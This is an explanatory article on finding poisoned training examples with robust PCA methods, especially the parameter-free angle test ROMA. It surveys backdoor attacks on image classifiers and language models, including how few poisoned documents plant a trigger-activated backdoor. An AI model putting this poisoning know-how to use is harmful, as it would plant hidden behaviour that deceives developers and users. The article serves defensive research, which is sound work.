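# Finding poisoned training examples with parameter-free robust PCA when the poison fraction and subspace dimension are unknown

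## What is the defender looking for, and what does she not know?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Such attacks are practical because developers gather much of their data from sources they cannot vet. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a demonstration that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, by buying expired domains that the dataset still pointed to.

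Many poisoning attacks aim to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker may change a limited fraction of the training set and has two aims. Inputs with the trigger should produce the output he chose, and performance on all other inputs should barely change, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. In an image classifier, the chosen output is a label, the target class, and the poisoned training examples carry that label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes. They marked images from one class with a small pattern, sometimes a single pixel, and added them to the training set labelled as another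 class. For many choices of pattern, 250 such images led the network to misclassify more than 90% of marked test images, while its accuracy on ordinary ones stayed at 92–93%, the same as a cleanly trained network's.

A defender who can find the poisoned examples can delete them and retrain. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a set of points varies most, and it has long been used to spot outliers. Robust PCA is a family of variants designed to withstand corrupted data. One branch uses the column-outlier model, which assumes that most points lie in one low-dimensional subspace and a few whole points do not. Some methods in this branch find the outliers without needing their number or the dimension of the subspace, and a defender against poisoning usually knows neither. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a parameter-free method on poisoned network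 features, so we can only infer how well one would work there.

### Why she looks inside the network

Some poisoned images are easy to spot by eye, such as a truck labelled "deer". Clean-label attacks are harder to spot because the attacker perturbs an image only slightly and keeps its correct label. Han and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label poisoned images.

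Statistics on the raw pixels also work poorly, because two clean photographs of birds differ in thousands of pixel values and one altered pixel is hard to detect among those differences. Tran and colleagues ran their detector directly on the input images and found the signal too weak, but it was strong enough in the later layers of the trained network. An input's representation at a given layer is the vector of activations that the layer produces for it. Training shapes representations to be useful for predicting labels. A trigger that always comes with the same label is very useful for this, so training tends to amplify the activations that respond to it. Tran and colleagues call the resulting separation between clean and poisoned representations a spectral signature.

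A theoretical result in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, September 2026) fits this account. The paper exactly solves a model with a single quadratic neuron trained on Gaussian data to find how strong a trigger must be as the poisoned share π shrinks. With fixed features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. When the model learns its features, the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger about three times as strong. In this model, the feature direction that the poison favours is the trigger itself. Feature learning therefore helps the attacker succeed with little poison, and it plausibly also gives the defender a direction to find.

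The defender cannot count on poisoned and clean examples being separable in the representation. As Khaddaj and colleagues point out, this is an assumption, and an attacker who knows of the defence can design poison that violates it.

### The feature matrix and its principal components

The defender trains a network on the whole suspect dataset, picks a layer, and feeds in every training example with a given label. Each example gives D activations at that layer, which she writes as a column. The N columns form a D × N feature matrix for that class. (Tran and colleagues put examples in rows, so their matrix is the transpose.) For CIFAR-10, N is about 5,000, and *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses representations with D = 4,096.

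The outlier fraction γ is the share of all columns that are outliers, which here are the poisoned ones. Hayase and colleagues instead use ε, the ratio of poisoned examples to clean examples of the target class. Adding 250 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones gives ε = 5% and γ = 250/5,250, or 4.8%.

A toy class with three features shows what PCA does with such a matrix. Its four clean columns are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (−1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −1). The third feature is always the sum of the first two, so all four points lie in one plane through the origin. That plane is a subspace of dimension 2, and the matrix has rank 2, meaning that every column can be built from two directions.

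PCA first subtracts the average column, which here is zero. It then finds the direction along which the squared lengths of the columns' projections have the largest total. Here that direction is (1, 1, 2), with a total of 6. The best direction at right angles to it is (1, −1, 0), with a total of 2, and the remaining direction, (1, 1, −1), has a total of 0. The square roots of these totals, 2.45, 1.41 and 0, are the singular values of the matrix, and the number of nonzero singular values is its rank. Real features contain noise, so their singular values shrink gradually without reaching zero, and the defender has to judge where structure gives way to noise to choose r, the dimension of the clean data.

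We now add a fifth, bad column, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which points straight out of the plane. After we subtract the new average, the singular values are 2.45, 1.41 and 0.77. An obvious test is to fit a subspace of some assumed dimension by PCA and flag the columns farthest from it. The table gives all the columns' distances, both with this bad column and with one four times as long.

| Assumed dimension | Short bad column: distance of each clean column | Short bad column: its own distance | Long bad column: distance of each clean column | Long bad column: its own distance |
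|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the bad column is short, the test works if the defender assumes dimension 2. If she assumes 1, every clean column looks slightly worse than the bad one, and if she assumes 3, every column fits and nothing stands out. When the bad column is long, no choice of dimension works. The column dominates the variance, so PCA's first direction points towards it and the fitted subspace passes through the point she wants to catch. Robust PCA was developed to address this second failure.

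### What she has and what she lacks

The defender has the full training set and the trained model, and she can retrain. Tran and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues both assume that the attacker has access to the training data and knows the defender's network design and training method, but does not train the model himself.

She has no examples that she knows to be clean, which is a harsher condition than many defences accept. Han and colleagues list methods that require 100 verified clean examples, several that require 1,000, and one, De-Pois, that by default uses 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. De-Pois's accuracy drops from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share falls towards 0.5%. Someone has to check all these examples one by one, with the inspection record described above, and even a few mistakes can ruin a defence. In tests of five such defences that Han and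 colleagues cite, performance collapsed once less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned, and for one detector a single poisoned image among 100 pushed results below a random baseline. It is therefore realistic to assume that the defender has no trusted data, although this leaves her with no reference for what normal looks like.

She also doesn't know which class is the target. She can test every class, but then most of the matrices she examines may contain no poison, and a good test should flag few or no columns in them. Tran and colleagues' procedure deletes a fixed number of examples from each class, whether or not it is poisoned. If she allowed for 500 poisoned examples per class on CIFAR-10, it would delete 750 from each of the ten classes, about 15% of the training set, even if only one class were poisoned.

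The defender also does not know how many examples are poisoned or the dimension r of the clean features. Hayase and colleagues begin by reducing the data to a chosen number of dimensions, and they found that no fixed number worked across their attacks.

### The price of a wrong count

That 750 comes from multiplying by 1.5. Tran and colleagues ask the user for an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, then delete 1.5 times that many examples, starting with the highest outlier scores. Hayase and colleagues kept the same factor. The margin allows for imperfect scores, but it offers little protection against a bad guess at the bound.

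If a defender assumes that 500 of the 5,000 examples in a class are poisoned, the rule deletes 750. If the true number is 50, at least 700 of the deleted examples are clean, about 14% of the clean data in the class. If the true number is 1,000, at least 250 poisoned examples remain. These are the best cases, in which the scores rank every poisoned example above every clean one. In the experiments of Hayase and colleagues, 250 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones were enough to create a backdoor that worked on 89% of triggered test images.

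Deleting clean examples wastes data and can also strengthen the backdoor. If the detector misses the poison and removes clean examples of the target class instead, the poisoned share of that class rises. Hayase and colleagues planted 125 poisoned images and ran Tran and colleagues' detector with the correct count. The backdoor worked on 62.7% of triggered test images without any defence, and on 83.4% after the clean-up and retraining. With 250 poisoned images the clean-up made almost no difference (89.0% before, 88.0% after), so it does not always strengthen the backdoor. But knowing the correct count is evidently not enough if the detector ranks the examples poorly.

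### How small the fraction can be

A defender can't easily justify assuming a conventional percentage for the poison fraction, given recent work on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining until then. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models saw proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The attack used a simple backdoor that made a model output gibberish after a trigger phrase.

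The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training. The attack's success there depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

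This makes it hard for the defender to guess a fraction, because the fraction an attacker needs falls as the dataset grows. Earlier pretraining studies typically assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If the defender applies the 1.5 rule with that figure to the largest model's 260 billion tokens, she deletes 390 million tokens to remove 420,000 poisoned ones. Even with a perfect ranking, she loses more than 900 clean tokens for each poisoned one.

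Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more complex behaviour, a harmful action by a software agent, and then put the models through a full, clean post-training pipeline. In a 4-billion-parameter model with poison at 0.1% of the corpus, the backdoor fired at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of triggered prompts. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4%, against none without the trigger. Each figure comes from a single training run. The backdoor therefore barely survives at the smaller fraction, which is still ten times the number of documents that sufficed for gibberish. In fine-tuning, Pallakonda, Hindsbo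 and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, again found that the count matters more than the share, though none of their backdoors took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The near-constant count therefore looks sound as a pattern, but the number itself depends on the behaviour and the training stage.

The effect of model size is less settled. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose from their smallest model to their largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model prefers an entity that planted public discussions favour, which is a milder effect. Preferences shifted even when poison made up 0.001% of tokens, but the larger models kept less of the shift after fine-tuning. The models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15% of it, while the 65-million-parameter model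 kept about 40%.

Pretraining text has no class labels, so a defender of a language model cannot build a separate matrix for each class in the same way, and the percentages above do not translate directly into values of γ for one class of images. In a labelled dataset, the poison is concentrated under one label, so γ for that class is much larger than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. For example, 50 poisoned images are 0.1% of a 50,000-image training set but 1% of a 5,000-image class.

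## What does the column-outlier model assume, and which methods need the unknown numbers?

The column-outlier model splits the defender's D × N feature matrix M into two parts:

M = L + C

L contains the clean examples. Its columns all lie in one subspace of dimension r, so its rank is r. C contains the outliers. It is non-zero in only γN columns, and L is zero in those same columns. *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit* (Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi, 2010) poses the problem of finding both the subspace and the non-zero columns of C without knowing r or the number and positions of the outliers. The defender mainly wants the non-zero columns of C, since they identify the examples to delete.

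Practical versions of the model add a small third term to every column to allow for noise in real features. The model also assumes that the subspace passes through the origin, but the features of a class may not average to zero. The defender can subtract an average, but the outliers shift that average too, and Lerman and Maunu (2018), in *An Overview of Robust Subspace Recovery*, warn that a small error in the centre can cause a large error in the subspace. Alternatively, the defender can leave the data uncentred and accept one extra dimension, because a line or plane that misses the origin fits inside a subspace with one more dimension.

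### Corrupted columns and corrupted entries

Many papers use the name "robust PCA" for a different model, M = L + S, in which the non-zero entries of S are scattered through the whole matrix. Any column may have a few wrong entries, and the aim is to repair them. A typical application is surveillance video, where each column is a frame, L is the slowly changing background and S is the people walking past. Vaswani, Bouwmans and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Subspace Learning*, illustrate the difference with a survey in which each column holds one participant's answers. The entry-wise model suits typing errors, which put a few wrong entries into many columns. If a malicious participant answers every question falsely, the whole-column model fits better.

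A poisoned example resembles the malicious participant. The attacker controls the entire example, and even a one-pixel trigger can change any of the D activations, because later layers combine information from the whole image. The theory of the entry-wise model doesn't apply here. Lerman and Maunu point out that most of it assumes the wrong entries fall uniformly at random across the matrix, but in this case they fill a few entire columns.

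*Coherence Pursuit* (Rahmani and Atia, 2016) defines an outlier as a column that does not lie entirely in the inlier subspace. The features of a poisoned image may therefore consist of ordinary content plus a component due to the trigger, and the column counts as an outlier if the trigger component extends outside the subspace. If an attacker keeps the poison's features inside the subspace, they count as clean under the model and none of the methods below can find them.

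### When the outliers are identifiable

If only one clean column extends in some direction, nothing in the data distinguishes it from an outlier. To exclude this case, Xu and colleagues measure how evenly the clean columns support the subspace. Each clean column has a leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the subspace depends on it. If L = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, the leverage of column i is the squared length of row i of V. The leverages add up to r, so their average over the (1−γ)N clean columns is r/((1−γ)N). The incoherence μ is the largest leverage divided by this average. In the toy class with three features, each of the four clean columns has leverage 0.5, so μ = 1, the best possible value. If one column alone supplies a direction, its leverage is 1 and μ rises to (1−γ)N/r.

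Too many outliers also make the problem ambiguous. Xu and colleagues note that if γ is at least 1/(r+1), no algorithm can separate clean from corrupted points without further assumptions. For example, if the points are divided equally among r+1 lines in independent directions, any r of the lines span an r-dimensional subspace containing every point except those on the remaining line. Each line is therefore an equally good candidate for the outliers. With 250 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, γ is exactly 1/21, so this ambiguity becomes possible once r reaches 20.

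However, it requires an unlucky arrangement of the clean points. Maunu and Lerman (2019), in *Robust Subspace Recovery with Adversarial Outliers*, show that if the clean points spread well through their subspace, the share of arbitrary outliers that can be tolerated in principle does not shrink as r grows. They still expect that, in the worst case, any efficient algorithm will need a ratio of clean points to outliers that grows in proportion to r.

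Most guarantees improve on this worst case by assuming something about the outliers. Rahmani and Atia distinguish two types. Unstructured outliers follow no low-dimensional pattern and are usually modeled as scattered uniformly at random over all D dimensions. Structured outliers are linearly dependent or clustered; they are few compared with the clean points but resemble one another. Poisoned examples that share a trigger are plausibly structured, since the spectral signature that Tran and colleagues found is a direction they have in common.

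### Outlier Pursuit and the outlier count

The most direct approach would be to find the split M = L + C that makes the rank of L and the number of non-zero columns of C as small as possible. That problem is intractable, so Xu and colleagues replace it with a convex one, which a computer can solve reliably:

minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖C‖₁,₂ subject to L + C = M

The nuclear norm ‖L‖\* is the sum of the singular values of L and is used in place of its rank. The norm ‖C‖₁,₂ is the sum of the column lengths of C and is used in place of the number of outliers. The weight λ sets the penalty for moving a column into C, so a higher λ leads to fewer outliers.

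The toy class with the bad column (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) shows how much the result depends on λ. The bad column is at right angles to the clean plane, and for such outliers Xu and colleagues derive a necessary and sufficient condition for the method to succeed. In the toy class, the condition requires λ to be between 0.71 and 1. Above 1, the bad column stays in L and goes undetected. Below 0.58, all five columns end up in C. The same range applies when the bad column is four times as long, because the condition depends only on the directions of the outliers. Ordinary PCA failed on that longer column whatever dimension the defender assumed.

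In general, Xu and colleagues prove that Outlier Pursuit finds the subspace and all the outliers exactly, in data without noise, if

γ/(1−γ) ≤ 9/(121μr), with λ = 3/(7√(γN)).

An upper bound on γ is enough, but the bound must itself satisfy the inequality. In a class with 5,000 clean images, 50 poisoned ones and μ = 1, a defender who knows the poison count sets λ to 0.061, and the theorem covers subspaces of up to 7 dimensions. If she guesses 500 instead, λ falls by a factor of √10, to 0.019, and the theorem requires μr to be at most 0.68. Neither μ nor r can be below 1, so the guarantee no longer applies. With 250 poisoned images, the theorem covers only r = 1, even if she knows the count.

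An overestimate is less harmful if the aim is to recover the subspace. Lerman and Maunu relay the argument that the method first removes all the outliers and then some clean points, and that the remaining points still span the right subspace when outliers are few. However, the defender loses the removed clean points as training data.

Lerman and Maunu found that the theorem's formula for λ performed poorly in their tests, and they instead used λ = 0.8√(D/N), which doesn't require an outlier count. For 5,250 columns with 4,096 features, this gives 0.71, compared with 0.027 from the theorem's formula. Under the condition for outliers at right angles to the clean subspace, λ must stay below about 0.80 if 250 such outliers point in random directions, so 0.71 is acceptable. If all 250 point the same way, λ must stay below 1/√250, or 0.063, and 0.71 would leave the poison in L. The count-free setting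 therefore suits unstructured outliers but fails on aligned ones, which a shared trigger would probably produce.

Outlier Pursuit can succeed far beyond what the theorem's inequality allows. In simulations with 400 columns and 400 features, it did so with 100 random outliers and r = 20. But when every outlier was a copy of the same vector, success depended on the product of r and γ, as the theory predicts.

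Xu and colleagues also tried real data, 220 handwritten 1s and 11 handwritten 7s. The 1s do not lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace, so they ranked the columns of C by length and looked for a threshold. All the 7s had long columns, but so did two oddly written 1s. A defender with real features would also have to choose a threshold. With noise, the theorem holds only for fewer outliers, because the constant drops from 9/121 to 9/1024. This allows at most 43 poisoned images among 5,000 clean images, even if r = 1.

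### Coherence Pursuit

Coherence Pursuit relies on clean columns resembling many other columns and outliers resembling few. Rahmani and Atia scale every column to length 1 and compute the inner product of each pair, which is the cosine of the angle between them. They score each column by summing the absolute values or squares of its cosines with all the others, and a low score indicates an outlier.

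Assume that N₁ clean columns are spread uniformly in a random r-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional feature space, that N₂ outliers point in random directions, and that scores use squared cosines. A clean column then has an average score of (N₁−1)/r + N₂/D, while an outlier averages at most (rN₁+N₂)/D. With 5,000 clean columns, 250 outliers, 4,096 features and r = 20, the clean average is about 250 and the outlier average is at most about 24.5. A small r helps because clean columns confined to fewer dimensions are more similar to one another.

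The guarantee makes this precise. Leaving out smaller terms, Coherence Pursuit recovers the exact subspace with probability at least 1−4δ if

(N₁/r)(1 − r²/D) > √(4(N₂/D) log(2DN₂/δ)).

The left side is positive only when r is below √D, which is 64 for 4,096 features. The smaller terms make the full condition much stricter. In the example above, with δ = 0.01, it holds only for r up to 6. The method again does better in practice than the theorem guarantees. In simulations with D = 100 and r = 10, just over 40 clean columns were enough for exact recovery among more than 3,000 random outliers. A second guarantee covers clustered outliers if they are few enough, although a large, tight cluster raises the scores of its own members.

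Computing the scores requires neither the poison fraction γ nor the subspace dimension r, but the defender needs one of them to use the scores. If she has an upper bound on γ, she can delete that share of the columns, starting with the lowest scores. If she knows r, she can take high-scoring columns until they span r dimensions, then measure every other column's distance from that subspace. For noisy data, Rahmani and Atia propose a sampling procedure with a threshold based on the noise level, which Lerman and Maunu describe as unknown in practice.

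Coherence Pursuit needs only one large matrix multiplication, which takes on the order of DN² operations. In Rahmani and Atia's timings on a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, close to the size of a CIFAR-10 class, Coherence Pursuit took 5.6 seconds and Outlier Pursuit took 811.

### Median and thresholding methods

Lerman and Maunu's Fast Median Subspace method looks for the r-dimensional subspace with the smallest sum of distances to the points, rather than the squared distances PCA uses, to limit the influence of distant points. It starts from a trial subspace, weights each point by one over its distance from that subspace so that farther points count less, fits a weighted PCA, and repeats with the new subspace.

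Minimizing the total unsquared distance can still select the wrong plane if one column is very long. In the toy class, the clean plane has a total of 3.46, all from the long bad column, because the clean columns lie in the plane. A plane through the bad column and the first clean column has a smaller total of 2.45, because only two columns lie outside it, each 1.22 away. If the defender first scales all columns to length 1, the clean plane has the smaller total, 1 compared with 1.73.

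Theory guarantees that Fast Median Subspace comes close to the true subspace only when there are enough samples and both the outliers and the clean points spread evenly in all the directions open to them. Under those conditions, it can handle any fixed outlier fraction below 1. In Lerman and Maunu's comparison on simulated data, it was the fastest of the most accurate methods. But the defender must supply r and then choose a distance from the subspace beyond which to delete a column.

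Thresholding methods alternate between fitting a subspace and deleting columns. TORP, by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, fits a PCA subspace, sets aside columns that are far from it or have unusually high leverage, and fits again. The user has to supply both the outlier fraction and the subspace dimension. The guarantee allows arbitrary outliers up to a fraction γ = 1/(128μ²r), which is at most 0.78% even for r = 1. It therefore doesn't cover 50 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, which is 1%.

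Lerman and Maunu also tested TORP on simulated face images, with other people's faces as outliers. With the correct outlier fraction γ, TORP was one of the two most accurate methods when the clean data varied equally in all nine directions of their subspace. When the variance differed between directions, as in the original photographs, it failed even with the correct γ.

### Searching for linear dependence

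The algorithm Hardt and Moitra (2013) present in *Algorithms and Hardness for Robust Subspace Recovery* needs neither number when the data contain no noise. It draws D columns at random, repeating until they are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with weights that are not all zero, adds up to zero. The columns with non-zero weights are then clean and span the whole subspace, and all columns outside this subspace are outliers. Arias-Castro and Wang (2017) emphasise in *RANSAC Algorithms for Subspace Recovery and Subspace Clustering* that the procedure does not require r.

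Hardt and Moitra's algorithm relies on a condition called general position, which means that any D columns are linearly independent if and only if at most r of them are clean. Outliers are then never part of a linear dependence, and a dependence among clean columns always involves r+1 of them. Under this condition, the algorithm works whenever the clean columns make up more than r/D of the data. For r = 100 and D = 4,096, that threshold is 2.4%, so the algorithm could tolerate a dataset made up almost entirely of outliers.

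They also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better. They prove that finding the subspace below the r/D share is at least as hard as small set expansion. This is the problem of detecting small groups of nodes with few connections to the rest of a graph, and computer scientists conjecture that it is intractable.

A defender's poison fraction is far from this limit, but the general-position assumption fits her data poorly. Two identical poisoned columns are linearly dependent, and the search could return their span as the clean subspace. Maunu and Lerman identify linearly dependent outliers as a problem for the method. Clean data can break the condition too. In the toy class, the third column is the negative of the first, and the fourth is the negative of the second. Every dependent set of three columns contains one of these pairs, so the search returns a line and treats the other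 two clean columns as outliers.

With noise, any D columns are almost certainly independent, so Hardt and Moitra's version for noisy data replaces the dependence check with a threshold on a determinant, which is close to zero when the columns are nearly dependent. Lerman and Maunu write that it is unclear how to set this threshold even for simple random noise, and that a single very short column can make the determinant small. The defender no longer needs γ or r, but she has to choose a threshold she knows just as little about.

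### Other ways to handle an unknown dimension

RANSAC, an older random-search method, draws only r+1 columns at a time and stops when they are linearly dependent. If r is unknown, Arias-Castro and Wang suggest starting with r = 1 and making a limited number of draws before moving to the next dimension. The number of draws needed at the right dimension is about (1/(1−γ))^(r+1). With 250 outliers among 5,250 columns, that is about 3 draws for r = 20 and 140 for r = 100, but more than 10 billion for r = 500. Because the search starts at r = 1, a pair of identical outliers can end it immediately with the wrong answer.

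Some methods, such as Tyler's estimator, postpone the choice of r. Tyler's estimator computes a covariance matrix, which records how much the data vary in each direction, and gives less weight to columns that stand out relative to that matrix. A column's length has no effect. The directions with the largest variances then give the clean subspace. In exact data in general position, this works whenever the clean share exceeds r/D, the same limit as Hardt and Moitra's. In noisy data, the defender still has to choose r by deciding where the large variances end. The estimator also needs at least as many columns as features. A class with 5,250 columns and 4,096 features meets this requirement, but one with 1,000 columns would not.

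The Geometric Median Subspace method also solves its main problem without r, which it uses only to select directions at the end. Its guarantee requires outliers that fill the whole space, and in practice at least 1.5D of them. With 4,096 features, that is 6,144 outliers, more than the number of examples in the entire class. One remedy is to add that many random columns. In Lerman and Maunu's face tests, this version had some success when the clean variance was equal in all directions but performed poorly when it was not.

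Dual principal component pursuit looks for a direction b orthogonal to as many columns as possible by minimizing the sum of the absolute inner products |xᵢᵀb|. The columns orthogonal to b lie in a subspace of dimension D−1. The original algorithm, by Tsakiris and Vidal, repeats the search inside that subspace until r dimensions remain, so it needs to know r. For r = 100 and D = 4,096, it takes 3,996 rounds. Lerman and Maunu note that noise can cause errors to accumulate over the rounds, and Rahmani and Atia report that linearly dependent outliers interfere with the method.

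When the data contain noise, the defender must choose at least one number for each of these methods. Menon and Kalyani designed their angle test, ROMA, to avoid this choice. The table compares the methods above, where T is the number of iterations.

| Method | Inputs the defender must supply | Outliers covered by the guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Pursuit | λ, which the theorem derives from a bound on γ; with noise, also a cut-off | Arbitrary, if γ/(1−γ) ≤ 9/(121μr) | T · ND² |
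| Coherence Pursuit | γ or r; with noise, possibly the noise level | Unstructured, even in large numbers; clustered, if few | DN² |
| Fast Median Subspace | r and a distance cut-off | Evenly scattered, in large samples | T · NDr |
| TORP | γ and r | Arbitrary, if γ ≤ 1/(128μ²r) | T · NDr |
| Hardt and Moitra's search | None without noise; a determinant threshold with noise | General position, if the clean share exceeds r/D | T · D³ |
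| RANSAC | r, or a limit on draws per dimension; with noise, a distance threshold | General position | Dr² per draw; draws grow exponentially with r |
| Tyler's estimator | r, after the main computation | General position, if the clean share exceeds r/D | T · (ND² + D³) |
| Geometric Median Subspace | r, after the main computation | Scattered through the whole space, at least 1.5D of them | T · (ND² + D³) |
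| Dual principal component pursuit | r, as the stopping point | Conditions that are hard to interpret; sensitive to linearly dependent outliers | D−r successive searches |

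## How does the parameter-free angle test set its threshold?

ROMA (Removal of Outliers using Minimum Angle) flags a column if it makes a large angle with every other column. Menon and Kalyani (2018), in *Structured and Unstructured Outlier Identification for Robust PCA*, call the test parameter-free because its threshold depends only on N and D, which the defender can read off her feature matrix. The test has four steps.

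1. Divide each column by its length, so that only its direction remains.
2. Compute the acute angle between every pair of columns, φᵢⱼ = arccos|xᵢᵀxⱼ|, which lies between 0° and 90°.
3. For each column, take the smallest of its N−1 angles as its score, qᵢ.
4. Flag the column as an outlier if qᵢ exceeds the threshold ζ.

Step 2 takes the absolute value so that a column and its negative count as the same direction, since both lie in the same subspaces. Without it, the defender would need one cut-off for angles near 0° and another for angles near 180°.

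Menon and Kalyani started from Coherence Pursuit, where the typical size of the summed cosines depends on γ and r. ROMA uses only the largest cosine, which corresponds to the smallest angle. For an outlier pointing in a random direction, the likely range of this angle depends only on N and D.

In the toy class with three features, every clean column has an exact opposite, so it scores 0°. The bad column scores 90° regardless of its length.

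### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

Suppose one direction is fixed and another is drawn at random. In three dimensions, the directions at an angle θ to the fixed one form a circle of latitude, which is longest at θ = 90°. In D dimensions, the circle becomes a sphere of radius sin θ, and the probability density of θ is proportional to (sin θ)^(D−2). For D = 100, the density at 60° is less than a millionth of the density at 90°.

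*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that this density is close to a normal distribution with mean π/2 and variance 1/(D−2), even for D as low as 5. If t is the deviation from a right angle, then sin θ = cos t, which is close to exp(−t²/2) for small t. Raising that to the power D−2 gives exp(−(D−2)t²/2), which has the shape of a normal curve. The standard deviation is 5.8° for D = 100 and 0.9° for D = 4,096.

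The angle between two random columns in an r-dimensional subspace follows the same distribution, with r in place of D. For r = 20 the standard deviation is 13.5°, so some pairs of clean columns are much closer together than random columns in the full space. With 900 clean columns in a 20-dimensional subspace and 100 random outliers, all in 100 dimensions, the median angle to the nearest neighbour is about 47° for clean columns and about 71° for outliers. A useful threshold has to fall between the two groups.

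### From one angle to a threshold

Menon and Kalyani choose ζ so that ROMA is unlikely to miss even one outlier. Their derivation begins with a single outlier and a single other column. Because the outlier's direction is random, it doesn't matter where the other column points or whether it is clean. The probability that their acute angle is at least c standard deviations below 90° is

2(1 − Φ(c)),

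where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor of 2 appears because the acute angle counts deviations on both sides of 90°.

ROMA misses the outlier if any of its N−1 angles is that small. By the union bound, the probability of a miss is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual angles, so it is at most 2(N−1)(1 − Φ(c)).

The number of outliers is unknown, but it cannot exceed N. A second union bound then puts the probability of missing any outlier at no more than 2N(N−1)(1 − Φ(c)). Menon and Kalyani set this equal to 1/N and solve for c, which gives

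C_N = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2N²(N−1))) and ζ = π/2 − C_N/√(D−2).

For D = 100 and N = 1,000, C_N is 6.11 and ζ is 54.6°. For D = 300 and N = 400, C_N is 5.65 and ζ is 71.2°.

The threshold ζ doesn't depend on the subspace dimension r, because the angle between a random outlier and any other column has the same distribution whatever r is. The outlier fraction γ would enter at the second union bound, but Menon and Kalyani replace the number of outliers, γN, with N. This lowers the threshold only slightly, because the tail of the normal distribution falls off quickly. If a defender with D = 100 and N = 1,000 knew that 5% of her columns were outliers, she could raise ζ only from 54.6° to 57.5°. The one remaining choice is the tolerated failure probability, which Menon and Kalyani fix in advance at 1/N.

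The normal approximation is also conservative. Far from 90°, the exact density is lower than the normal curve, so the approximation overestimates the probability that a random pair falls below ζ. For D = 100 and N = 1,000, the true probability is about a quarter of the approximate one. In very few dimensions, however, the formula gives unusable thresholds. For the toy class, the threshold is −58°, so ROMA would flag all five columns even though their scores separate perfectly.

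### What the guarantee covers

The first half of the guarantee is that ROMA flags every unstructured outlier with probability at least 1 − 1/N, whatever the values of γ and r. This holds at any level of Gaussian noise, because the noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so a random direction remains random after the noise is added.

The derivation relies entirely on the outliers pointing in random directions and never uses the assumption that the clean columns lie in a subspace. Two poisoned columns that nearly coincide would give each other low scores. Menon and Kalyani therefore add a second stage, ROMA_N, for outliers that resemble one another, and an adjustment for data whose average angle is not 90°.

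A test that flagged every column would also satisfy this half of the guarantee, so its value to the defender depends on how many clean columns it keeps. Menon and Kalyani say that a method has the exact recovery property if, with high probability, it keeps all the clean columns and flags all the outliers. They do not prove that ROMA has this property, but they give a condition under which it should keep a sizable share of the clean columns. On average, the acute angle between two clean columns is π/2 − √(2/(π(r−2))), and a column's smallest angle is no larger than this on average. Requiring this value to be at most ζ gives

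r ≤ 2(D−2)/(πC_N²) + 2.

For D = 300 and N = 400, the limit is 7.9. Noise lowers it, because it pushes clean columns apart. With a hundredth as much energy in the noise as in the signal, the corresponding condition gives 3.5. (The proof in their appendix actually arrives at twice the angular allowance for noise that the stated condition contains, which would lower the limit to 2.7.)

This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. It uses the average angle to one other clean column, whereas ROMA takes the smallest of what may be hundreds of angles. Menon and Kalyani consider the distribution of that smallest angle too difficult to derive and suggest estimating it by simulation. But for any one clean column, the angles to the other clean columns are independent, a fact that Heckel and Bölcskei (2013), in *Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding*, use in a proof about a similar test.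 If p is the probability that two clean columns are within ζ of each other, and there are N₁ clean columns, then ROMA wrongly flags a given clean column with probability

(1 − p)^(N₁−1),

apart from the negligible chance that an outlier lies within ζ of it.

For D = 300 and N = 400, with half the columns clean and no noise, this formula gives a loss of less than 1% of the clean columns for r up to 48, and half of them at about r = 80. The practical limit on r is thus several times higher than 7.9.

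The number of clean columns matters as well as the dimension. The table applies the formula to D = 100, N = 1,000 and r = 20, where p is 0.6%.

| Outlier fraction γ | Clean columns | Clean columns wrongly flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2 or 3 |
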